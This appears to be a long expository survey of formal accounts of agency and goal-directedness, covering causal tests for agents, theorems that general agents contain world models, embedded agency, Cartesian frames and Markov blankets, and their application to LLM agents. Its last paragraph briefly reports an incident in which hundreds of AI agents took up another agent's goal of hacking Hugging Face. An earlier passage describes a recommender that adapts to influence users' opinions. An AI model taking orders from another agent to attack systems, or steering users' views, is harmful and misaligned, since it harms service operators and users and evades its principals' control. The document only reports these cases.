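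MEG already handles this case, because it gives every policy a score of zero when no action makes a difference. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this but reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but equal scores of zero are no reason to attribute the goal to any of them. When there is no cheese to find, the score can't be used to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't, but nor could anyone distinguish them by watching them move. The same answer covers their example of a stone that craves cheese but can't move, as they say it might.

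In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If all policies have the same expected utility, the best prediction is an even choice and the MEG score is zero. This holds even if the mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility, although Rajcic and Søgaard think that this possibility makes the verdict depend on how one formalises the situation. *Agents and Devices* gives no credit either, because an agent that considers all four moves equally good will pick each with probability 1/4. The verdict changes only if we change the goal. For example, a mouse that always goes left scores highly for the goal of entering the black hole from the right-hand side. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded that the score depends on the target variables in this way.

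The objection about two mice is harder to answer. Both can smell the cheese, and each observes the other's decision as it makes its own. The causal model would then need an arrow from each decision to the other, but this kind of model cannot contain such a loop. Also, when one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Models from game theory can represent such reasoning, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

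Part of this difficulty disappears if we want to measure only one mouse and know how the other responds. We can then treat the second mouse as part of the environment, and break the loop by letting each mouse see only the other's previous move. A successful bluff counts as a good move because it leads to the cheese, whereas it would look like a mistake if we left the second mouse out of the model. The difficulty remains when the second mouse continually adapts to the first, or when nobody can find out how it would respond to moves the first mouse never makes. Both are likely among people or interacting AI systems.

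The definitions do not resolve the objection about granularity. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this particular piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. If the only cheese in the grid is always the same piece, "this piece" and "any piece" predict the same moves and get the same MEG score. ADAM would select whichever goal is simpler to describe, but that may not be the mouse's goal. In CliffWorld, two such goals did predict different behaviour, and the narrower one scored higher.

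Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. They don't object to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. The inventors of the measures take a similar view, since Orseau and colleagues offer a subjective probability and MacDermott and colleagues speak of evidence. But the dispute over granularity is partly empirical, and nobody has collected the data yet. If an experimenter replaces the cheese with a new piece and the mouse goes after it just as readily, the mouse did not want only the old piece. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that a true goal should still predict behaviour after someone changes the environment, while a spurious one should not.

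## Testing for goals by changing the environment

Watching a thermostat does not reveal whether it wants the room to be at 20°C or merely closes a switch whenever its reading falls below 20°C. Levine proposes connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and leaves it running, because the room only gets colder. The switch explanation predicts this behavior, but the goal explanation does not, since a person who wanted a warm room would turn the air conditioner off.

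Rewiring the thermostat is an intervention, which replaces the mechanism of one variable in a causal model (the probabilities of its values given its direct causes) and leaves the others alone. This is different from observing a variable, as Levine explains with smoke and fire. Suppose a building has a fire on 1% of days, and smoke on 90% of the days with a fire and 1% of the days without. Someone who sees smoke should raise the probability of a fire from 1% to 48%. Someone who makes the smoke with a smoke machine should leave it at 1%, because smoke no longer depends on fire. In the usual notation,

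$$P(\text{fire} \mid \text{smoke}) = 0.48, \qquad P(\text{fire} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{smoke})) = 0.01.$$

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be the ideal size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues, in comparing agents with devices, consider only what a system actually does, and so could mistake the rock for an agent.

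To look for adaptation, they give each ordinary variable in the causal model a second variable that represents its mechanism. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, explain this with the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. The ordinary variables are whether he turns on the sprinkler and how green the grass becomes. The mechanism variables are his watering policy and the way the grass responds to water. If somebody replaces the lawn with grass that needs less water, Mr Jones will water it less. The model therefore has an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy, although the sprinkler affects the grass and not the other way round. Adaptation can be fast, as when a person who feels cold puts on a coat, or slow, as when a species grows warmer fur over many generations.

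The main example in *Discovering Agents* is another mouse in search of cheese, this time on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right without seeing the cheese, which is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

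$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.$$

The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule and the numbers $p$ and $q$. If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, a mouse that wants the cheese will learn to head left. It will also learn to head left if $q$ stays at 0.9 but $p$ falls to 0.25, because slipping is then the best way to end up on the right. The mouse cannot adapt to a change it knows nothing about, so the experimenter has to keep each change in place for many rounds, until the mouse has finished learning.

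The experimenter varies one mechanism at a time, holds the rest fixed, and draws an arrow from that mechanism to any other that responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese. To find out what the mouse values for its own sake, the experimenter cuts a variable off from everything it affects and repeats the test. To cut off the mouse's position, the experimenter gives it cheese in half of all rounds wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut. The mouse goes on adapting to the cheese's location, so the experimenter labels getting the cheese as the utility.

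The test labels a variable as a decision only if the variable stops adapting to changes in the environment when it no longer has any effects. For example, a mouse has no reason to adapt its choice of direction to the location of some cheese if someone will carry it to a random square whatever it chooses. A wooden door also adapts in a sense, because it sticks more in a damp climate. But it would stick even if nothing depended on whether it opened, so it is not making a decision.

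Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds all the decisions and utilities, and assigns them to the right agents, under five assumptions. The strongest is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention. Agents must also break ties in a fixed way, so that they don't change their behaviour for no reason, and only decisions may pass the test for decisions. The experimenter must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. The fifth assumption rules out some arrangements of agents and utilities, including two agents that share one utility. For example, if a robot tries to satisfy the preferences of the person it works with, the procedure counts the two as a single agent.

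The theorem assumes that a system consists of rational agents and ordinary mechanisms, and shows that experiments can tell them apart. It therefore doesn't show that everything that adapts is a rational agent. Without the full set of assumptions, the procedure still finds any decision that visibly responds to the interventions, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

The thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it follows the same rule after the rewiring. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control an air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created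 them. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on how long the experimenter allows for adaptation and on whether redesign counts as adaptation.

The test can also help identify what a system is trying to influence. Tom Everitt and colleagues had suggested removing a content recommender's incentive to change its users' opinions by scoring it on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, instead of on actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues objected that engineers commonly build such models from past clicks, which already reflect how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions. If opinions responded differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and training would produce a different recommender. Since the recommender adapts to how it influences people, Kenton and colleagues interpret the influence as goal-directed.

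MacDermott and colleagues, in their paper on maximum entropy goal-directedness, object that the procedure's answer can depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. If the diagram has no mechanism variables and treats the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees, the procedure finds no agent, although the mouse is essentially the same. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the answer is yes or no, whereas Dennett treated agency as a matter of degree. Their own measure avoids both problems, but it can give a falling stone as high a score as a perfect mouse. The adaptation test excludes the stone, which would fall the same way whatever the result.

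### What robust behaviour reveals

An agent that kept the room warm after any such rewiring would have to respond correctly to what each mechanism does. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that one can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from such an agent's behaviour.

The agent makes a single decision, and its utility depends on this decision and on the environment, part of which the agent may not see. The decision does not affect the environment variables that matter for the utility, so the theorem covers tasks like diagnosis but not MDPs. The theorem also excludes problems where one decision is best in every environment, because an agent could solve these without knowing anything about the environment. A tester who knows the utility function changes the environment, tells the agent what has changed, and records its new policy. The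 tester can fix a variable, apply a function to its value, hide observations from the agent, or choose between such changes at random.

Levine illustrates the method with a choice between two treatments. Suppose a doctor practises on simulated patients, whose infections are either bacterial or viral but look the same. An antibiotic cures only bacterial infections, an antiviral drug cures only viral ones, and the doctor's utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. We want to find $b$, the probability that the doctor's choices imply for a bacterial infection after a hospital stay.

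With probability $q$, we present a patient whom we have sent to hospital, and otherwise we present one to whom we have given a viral infection. The doctor knows $q$ but not which kind of patient has come. The antibiotic works with probability $qb$ and the antiviral drug with probability $1 - qb$. As we increase $q$, an optimal doctor switches to the antibiotic at the value $q^*$ where these are equal:

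$$q^* b = 1 - q^* b, \quad\text{so}\quad b = \frac{1}{2q^*}.$$

If the doctor switches at $q^* = 0.625$, then $b = 0.8$. We can repeat the test with patients kept out of hospital. If the probability is now 0.3, a stay in hospital must affect the kind of infection. When the probability is below one half, we mix in patients with a bacterial infection instead of a viral one. Finally, we leave hospital stays and infections as they are, and again observe only which of the two drugs the doctor chooses. If these choices imply that 55% of infections are bacterial, we can solve $0.8h + 0.3(1-h) = 0.55$ and conclude that half of the patients have been in hospital.

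Richens and Everitt extend this method to any finite number of variables. For almost all problems of this kind, an optimal agent's choices are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

If the agent is not optimal, the precision of our inference depends on the agent's regret, which is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. With a regret of up to 0.1, the doctor might switch anywhere between $q = 0.56$ and $q = 0.69$, so we could infer any value of $b$ from 0.73 to 0.89. When the regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it, and we may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after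 any of these changes, for any utility function of the same variables.

The theorem assumes that the agent does well after every such intervention on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot see. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes has learned only part of the causal model. The method also requires exact knowledge of the agent's policy after each change. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if each one showed only a single action.

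### What competence at many goals reveals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and change the goal instead. The environment is an MDP without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the current state and chooses its actions deterministically.

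A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that, for $n > 1$, the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ with

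$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. We ask a robot to push it ten times and achieve either of two results: at most $r$ openings, or more than $r$. The robot's first action commits it to one of these results, and an optimal robot commits to the more likely one. For $r = 6$ it should choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance, and for $r = 7$ it should choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. We can infer from this switch that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes give a narrower range.

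For a transition with probability 0.7, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ at depth 101 determines the probability to within 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate determines it to within 0.2 at the same depth, and to within 0.02 at depth 10,001. So even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if it maintains this success rate over very long sequences. For a rare transition with probability 0.001, however, the bound at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may encode almost nothing about unusual accidents.

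The result also fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

They tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. Yet the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall from the best success rate stayed within 4%. Good average performance may therefore be enough for the method to work in practice, at least in small environments.

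Richens and colleagues consider their theorem to settle a dispute about whether intelligent behaviour needs a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can do without representations of it. If the theorem's assumptions hold, any agent that is competent at such a wide range of long tasks must have a policy that encodes the transition probabilities, however it was trained. Learning to be this general is then at least as hard as learning how the environment works.

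Planning for different goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. Suppose the air pressure and the needle of a barometer always move together. A robot that knows how both will change after each of its actions can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone might interfere, for instance by jamming the needle.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot fully observe the state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The method fails without this limit because a robot that tosses a coin before each bet always has at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet nothing can be learned from its choices.

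Cifuentes also finds simpler bets that work for deterministic agents. If an optimal robot would rather try for three openings of the door in a row than for one failure, but would rather try for one failure than for four openings in a row, then $p^3 \ge 1-p \ge p^4$, so the door must open between 68% and 72% of the time. With bets like these, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to $(\log n)/n$. Real agents are better at some tasks than at others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) uses sets of goals whose best chance of success depends on only one transition probability. A tester can then certify that part of the model without assuming that the agent is competent everywhere.

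### Behaviour that contains a model

These theorems concern the information in a policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show that the agent stores a model or uses one to plan. A lookup table like the one for the coin game would meet the theorems' assumptions if it listed a good action for every goal and history. We could work out the transition probabilities from the table, although an agent using it would only look up actions and never calculate with those probabilities.

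Cifuentes gives a stranger example, in which all the states look the same to the agent. After its first action, the agent can do no better at the test goals than by moving at random, and it may achieve a goal without finding out. Only the first action, which chooses between the two bets, reveals anything about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states and allowing unlimited time. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent in this environment would not need to know the transition probabilities.

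The theorems also assume that the tester knows the goal. In the 2024 theorem the tester knows the utility function, and in the 2025 theorem the tester sets the goals that the agent tries to achieve. If we don't know what the doctor values, we can't infer the doctor's beliefs from the switching point alone. A doctor who values both kinds of cure equally and believes that 80% of the hospital patients have bacterial infections switches drugs at $q = 0.625$. So does a doctor who values curing a bacterial infection three times as much and believes that 40% of the hospital patients have one. More tests might distinguish these two doctors, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out any general method of recovering the goal from behaviour alone, so these tests can't identify both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

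The method recovers a model of the real environment, which might differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm would recover the agent's own model if we assume its behaviour is nearly optimal according to that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, and the original question was whether it does.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem proves much less than the title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible responds to each state in a fixed way, and Conant and Ashby interpret this response as a model. But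 the response could be the same in every state. For example, a rock that completely blocks a pipe keeps the flow at zero, so by this standard it would be a model of the water supply.

Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues reinterpret the old claim in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They prove that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. The observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the rock. The theorem therefore applies to many more systems than Richens and colleagues' theorem, but it implies less about each one. We can check the probability we infer from the robot's bets by counting how often the door opens. We could not run the same test on a thermostat, because we can't ask it to pursue a different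 goal.

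## Whether agency depends on where the observer draws the boundary

Testing whether a thermostat or a robot has a goal requires first deciding which part of the world is the thermostat or the robot. The standard models take this boundary as given, and the agent and its environment affect each other only through actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and compares them to Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the best input, and nothing in the game can damage his brain.

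Emmy, their other character, is a robot inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than this world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same materials as everything else, so she may have to predict events such as a power cut or a change to her own program. The world may also contain another robot that runs the same program and has had the same experiences. It is then unclear whether Emmy should choose as if she controlled one robot or both. Demski and Garrabrant say the answer depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

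### What goes wrong when an agent models itself

A dualistic agent works out what each action would lead to and picks the best one. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how this can fail for an agent that knows its own program. The agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the \$10, it can't use conditional probabilities to calculate what taking the \$5 would be worth, because that means dividing by the probability of taking the \$5, which is zero.

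An agent that relies on logical proofs may even take the \$5. Suppose it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the \$5 I get $x$, and if I take the \$10 I get $y$", where $x$ is greater than $y$. If it finds one it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. Let $P$ be the statement that the agent gets \$5 if it takes the \$5, and nothing if it takes the \$10. If $P$ had a proof, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the \$5. The first half of $P$ would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the \$10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, then implies that $P$ has a proof, so the agent finds it and takes the \$5.

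One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random so that it learns what every action leads to, but the same action can have different consequences when it is a habit. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would not hire an applicant that steals on purpose. An agent that had learned only from its random thefts would conclude that it gains by stealing.

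It is obvious to us that the agent should take the \$10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we are looking at the problem from outside. When we ask which agent would do best, we have already separated the agent from the rest of the universe and treated the rest as a function of which agent we choose.

Learning is harder for Emmy too. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, but Emmy cannot store even one hypothesis that describes the whole world, including herself. Her predictions can still be nearly as good as those of her best hypothesis, but her beliefs may oscillate forever, and she may misidentify causes.

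### Moving the boundary

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) keeps the division between agent and environment but allows it to be drawn in different places. A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ contains the agent's options, $E$ contains the possible states of the environment, and $a \cdot e$ is the world that results from $a$ and $e$. We can write the frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

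Suppose two people are rowing a boat. Each can row or rest, and the river is calm or rough. If the crew is the agent, the table of outcomes has four rows for the crew's options and two columns for the river's states. If only the left rower is the agent, the right rower belongs to the environment, and the table has two rows and four columns. Both tables contain the same eight outcomes. But the crew may be able to keep the boat straight whatever the river does, while the left rower can't without the other's help. In general, moving part of the agent into the environment turns an agent with options $X \times Y$ and environment $Z$ into an agent with options $X$ and environment $Y \times Z$.

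An agent can also become smaller by committing never to use some of its options, which deletes rows from the table. Garrabrant and colleagues define subagents in general and prove that one can get from an agent to any of its subagents by deleting rows and then moving some of the remaining choices into the environment.

The table also depends on how much detail we record. In one example, someone can ask for chocolate or not, and the kitchen contains oranges or apples, with or without chocolate, which makes four columns. If the person likes both fruits equally and we record only how much they enjoy the snack, the orange and apple columns with chocolate become identical, as do the two without. We can then reduce the table to two columns, one for chocolate and one for no chocolate.

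Every frame still assumes that the agent can freely choose any of its rows, and this assumption causes trouble in the five-and-ten problem. The theory shows exactly what changes when we redraw the boundary, but it does not yet include probabilities, and it gives no rule for choosing a frame.

### Universal agents that predict their own actions

AIXI is a dualistic agent, since it cannot represent itself as part of the world. An obvious fix is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI and test it in a simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns the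 rule reliably. The predictor's hypotheses gain weight by predicting the actions well, so the actions can distort its predictions of the rewards.

This is a worst case. No computer program could produce such a sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never choose one. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that the predictor learns every deterministic environment if one rescales its probabilities to always add up to 1.

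Alexander Meulemans and colleagues go further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by making each of an agent's hypotheses a whole universe, including the agent's own policy. This creates a circularity when there are several agents. If we add one agent's best policy to another agent's hypotheses, the second agent's best policy may change, and the new policy may be missing from the first agent's hypotheses. They prove that a predictor can avoid this if its hypotheses already include universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

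An agent that predicts its own behavior can act differently as a result. Suppose two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get \$3 each if both cooperate and \$1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets \$5 and the other gets nothing. Under classical game theory, both should defect. But an agent that thinks the other copy is 90% likely to make the same choice expects \$2.70 from cooperating and \$1.40 from defecting. The agents in this theory treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents in this way. They are encouraged to do so by their preference for simple hypotheses, which gives universes with similar agents a higher prior probability. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, whereas two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000.

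Genewein and colleagues say this theory allows a universal agent to consider itself and others like it as part of its environment. However, a history in the theory is still an alternating sequence of actions and percepts from fixed lists, so somebody has chosen the boundary between agent and environment in advance. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model without this boundary, in which the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter say the model seems to capture every problem of embedded agency, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

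### Markov blankets

If the world contained natural boundaries, nobody would have to choose one. Karl Friston, who developed active inference, proposed that a living thing's boundary is a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables $B$ that makes the inside $I$ and the outside $O$ statistically independent:

$$p(I, O \mid B) = p(I \mid B)\, p(O \mid B).$$

Someone who knows the state of a system's Markov blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a cell, the blanket might be the membrane.

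Markov blankets are very common, however. Suppose ten small magnets sit in a row at a steady temperature, and each influences only its neighbours. Once we know which way the third and seventh magnets point, knowing the directions of those between them doesn't help us predict the rest, so the two magnets form a blanket. The row has 35 such pairs with at least one magnet between them and at least one outside, and none of these pairs encloses an agent.

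In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that the meaning of "Markov blanket" has changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as features of a statistical model that show which variables one can ignore when predicting another. Friston and others treat them as physical boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues object that this requires philosophical assumptions beyond the mathematics.

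*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) showed that different papers had defined the blanket in ways that were not equivalent. It also gave counterexamples to an early argument that the inside of a blanket will appear to infer what is outside. In reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr discussed how the variables may influence one another and distinguished exact from approximate inference. If the argument needs conditions on these influences, a blanket alone is not enough to show that a system has anything like beliefs.

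A defender of Markov blankets can accept that the modeller chooses the variables. After that choice, it is a matter of fact whether the inside and outside are independent given the blanket, and one can check this against data. But this independence doesn't explain why one blanket among many should count as an agent's boundary.

Agents also move and replace their parts. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, and a small pattern called a glider travels across it. The glider occupies different cells as it moves, so it can't be identified with any fixed set of them. In the thesis that defined entities as patterns across space and time, Biehl notes that methods that pick out structures at a single moment must then match them with structures at the next. The matching becomes ambiguous when gliders collide. Friston's proposal had the same problem,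 at least as it stood in 2018.

### Reference frames

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to make four choices, one for each condition for agency, and that the boundary is only one of them. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

In an example from Niels Bohr, a person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, we could count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers. Where we draw the boundary can even change which policy is optimal.

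To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, an observer has to choose causal variables. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it has not acted, but we can say this only because our model includes the ball. An observer also needs a standard for meaningful goals, to rule out attributing to a broken thermostat the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C. Finally, a thermostat that follows a fixed rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

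These examples make a good case that judgements of agency involve choices. But Abel and colleagues offer neither a proof nor a mathematical definition of a reference frame, and most of their claims concern "many" or "nearly all" systems. A person might still be an agent in every reasonable frame and a stone in none. They also compare agency with velocity, but physicists have rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another and know which quantities are the same in all frames. A theory of agency would need similar rules, which the argument lacks. Cartesian frames provide some for the boundary.

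Once someone has fixed the frame, the answer is not arbitrary. By Kenton and colleagues' test, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat and its design process together are one. These statements are compatible, and an experiment could show either to be false. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency as a system's ability to make a lasting difference to what happens, whether or not it has goals, and measures this exactly in a small simulated world. The paper makes explicit that the measurement depends on how that world is described, and it assumes the system's available actions instead of discovering them.

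Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If some frames predict or explain better than others, there are reasons to choose them.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett took a position between the view that agents are simply there and the view that observers invent them. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every bit, whether or not anyone has found it. Suppose a grid of 10,000 black and white squares is a checkerboard with 1% of its squares the wrong colour. A full list takes 10,000 bits, but "checkerboard, with these exceptions" takes about 800. If half the squares were wrong at random, describing the grid as a checkerboard would save no bits.

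Dennett applied this to the Game of Life. Someone who recognises a glider can predict where it will be hundreds of steps later without calculating what each cell does, though the prediction fails if the glider hits something. One could even build a chess-playing computer out of such patterns. An observer could then predict the states of a huge number of cells by working out a good chess move. The rules of the Game of Life apply only to cells, but an observer who ignored the chess would miss an efficient way to predict what those cells do.

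As with the intentional stance, the observer does not decide how well a description works. Counting Bohr's stick as part of the person may give a simpler account of their behavior while they feel their way along a dark corridor, but not after they put the stick down. Two observers may still prefer different descriptions, one a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Dennett thought that both could predict successfully, and that there need not be any further fact about which observer had found the true beliefs and desires. Observers can therefore disagree to some extent about agents, but the lectern still does not count as one.

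### Agency as a kind of mechanism

Other researchers want an account of agency that does not depend on an observer. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues object that Abel and colleagues make agency depend on the observer's perspective. Kagan's group proposes examining how a system processes information, which can distinguish a planner from a lookup table that behaves identically.

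Kagan and colleagues distinguish systems that only react to their current input, systems that also have a memory but follow a fixed rule, and systems whose rule changes as a result of what they do. In the last kind, the rule $T_t$ turns the input $I_t$ into a response $R_t$, and the response then helps to determine the next rule (leaving out random noise):

$$R_t = T_t[I_t], \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).$$

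They hold that only such adaptive systems can be agents, though not all of them are. To show that one can measure whether a system is adaptive, they simulated two memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltages they have received. One was ordinary, and the other slowly adjusted its own sensitivity. When they sped up the input from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant level, while the adaptive one's rose.

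Classifying a system still requires a choice, even though the measurement does not depend on anyone's opinion. If we count the adaptive memristor's sensitivity as part of its memory instead of part of its rule, the device has a larger memory and a fixed rule, because the equations that govern the sensitivity never change. Abel and colleagues make the same point about adaptation. Thermostats are hard to classify for a simpler reason. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats both among the systems that only react and among those with a memory, and the one they simulate follows a fixed switching schedule, whatever its input.

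Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, put the important boundary inside the system. They argue that the intentional stance may predict an action but does not explain how the action began. They want the explanation to involve a higher level of organisation, as when a person's decision moves an arm. The difficulty is that higher-level features normally depend entirely on lower-level ones. If $x_t$ is the state of the neurons and $X_t = h(x_t)$ is the higher-level feature, then

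$$x_{t+1} = p(x_t, X_t) = p(x_t, h(x_t)),$$

so the neurons alone determine what happens next, and $X_t$ adds nothing.

To avoid this, they give the higher level something that can change independently, namely an equation that the lower level tries to satisfy. As a simple example, let $X$ multiply a number by $a$ and let $Y$ add $b$, where $a$ and $b$ belong to the lower level. If the equation requires $X$ and $Y$ to give the same result in either order, the error is

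$$a(n+b) - (an+b) = b(a-1).$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the error is 4, and a feedback process adjusts the numbers until the error reaches zero, perhaps at $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. If the higher level then switches to the equation $X(n) = Y(n)$, the error becomes −2 and the adjustment starts again. In the model, an act begins with such a switch, and the law that governs the switches plays the role of the "I".

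The model shows how a change of goal inside a system can start an action without any new input, but it is less clear that the model gives the higher level independent causal power. Ohmura and colleagues say that a physical system could implement their model, so something physical must store the current equation. If we include that storage in the lower level, a single set of laws governs the whole system, and we can eliminate the higher level by the same substitution as before. Whether the "I" has its own causal power therefore depends on which variables the modeller assigns to the lower level. Ohmura and colleagues also take the division between the system and its environment as given, and acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system could determine meaningful goals for itself.

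## Applying the formal models to trained AI systems

Developers make a large language model by training a neural network to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They don't write a utility function or a world-model into it. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, with no labels for beliefs or goals. To apply the formal models to such a system, a researcher first has to choose what to count as the agent.

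### The model, the loop and the character

A language model's weights alone make a poor agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes a language model in its basic form as stateless, meaning it turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. Developers build an agent by running the model in a loop, with a memory and with tools such as a web browser. The model's responses become actions, and the results go into its next prompt. The loop, rather than the weights, stores the history that a policy depends on.

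Suppose a travel assistant books an afternoon flight because its file of notes records that the user hates early flights. If we count the notes as part of the agent, the agent prefers late flights, but if we count them as part of the environment, it has no such preference and only follows its notes. The same weights with different notes could produce the opposite choice. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal. A test of the weights alone would probably have missed the goal, because it came from outside the weights.

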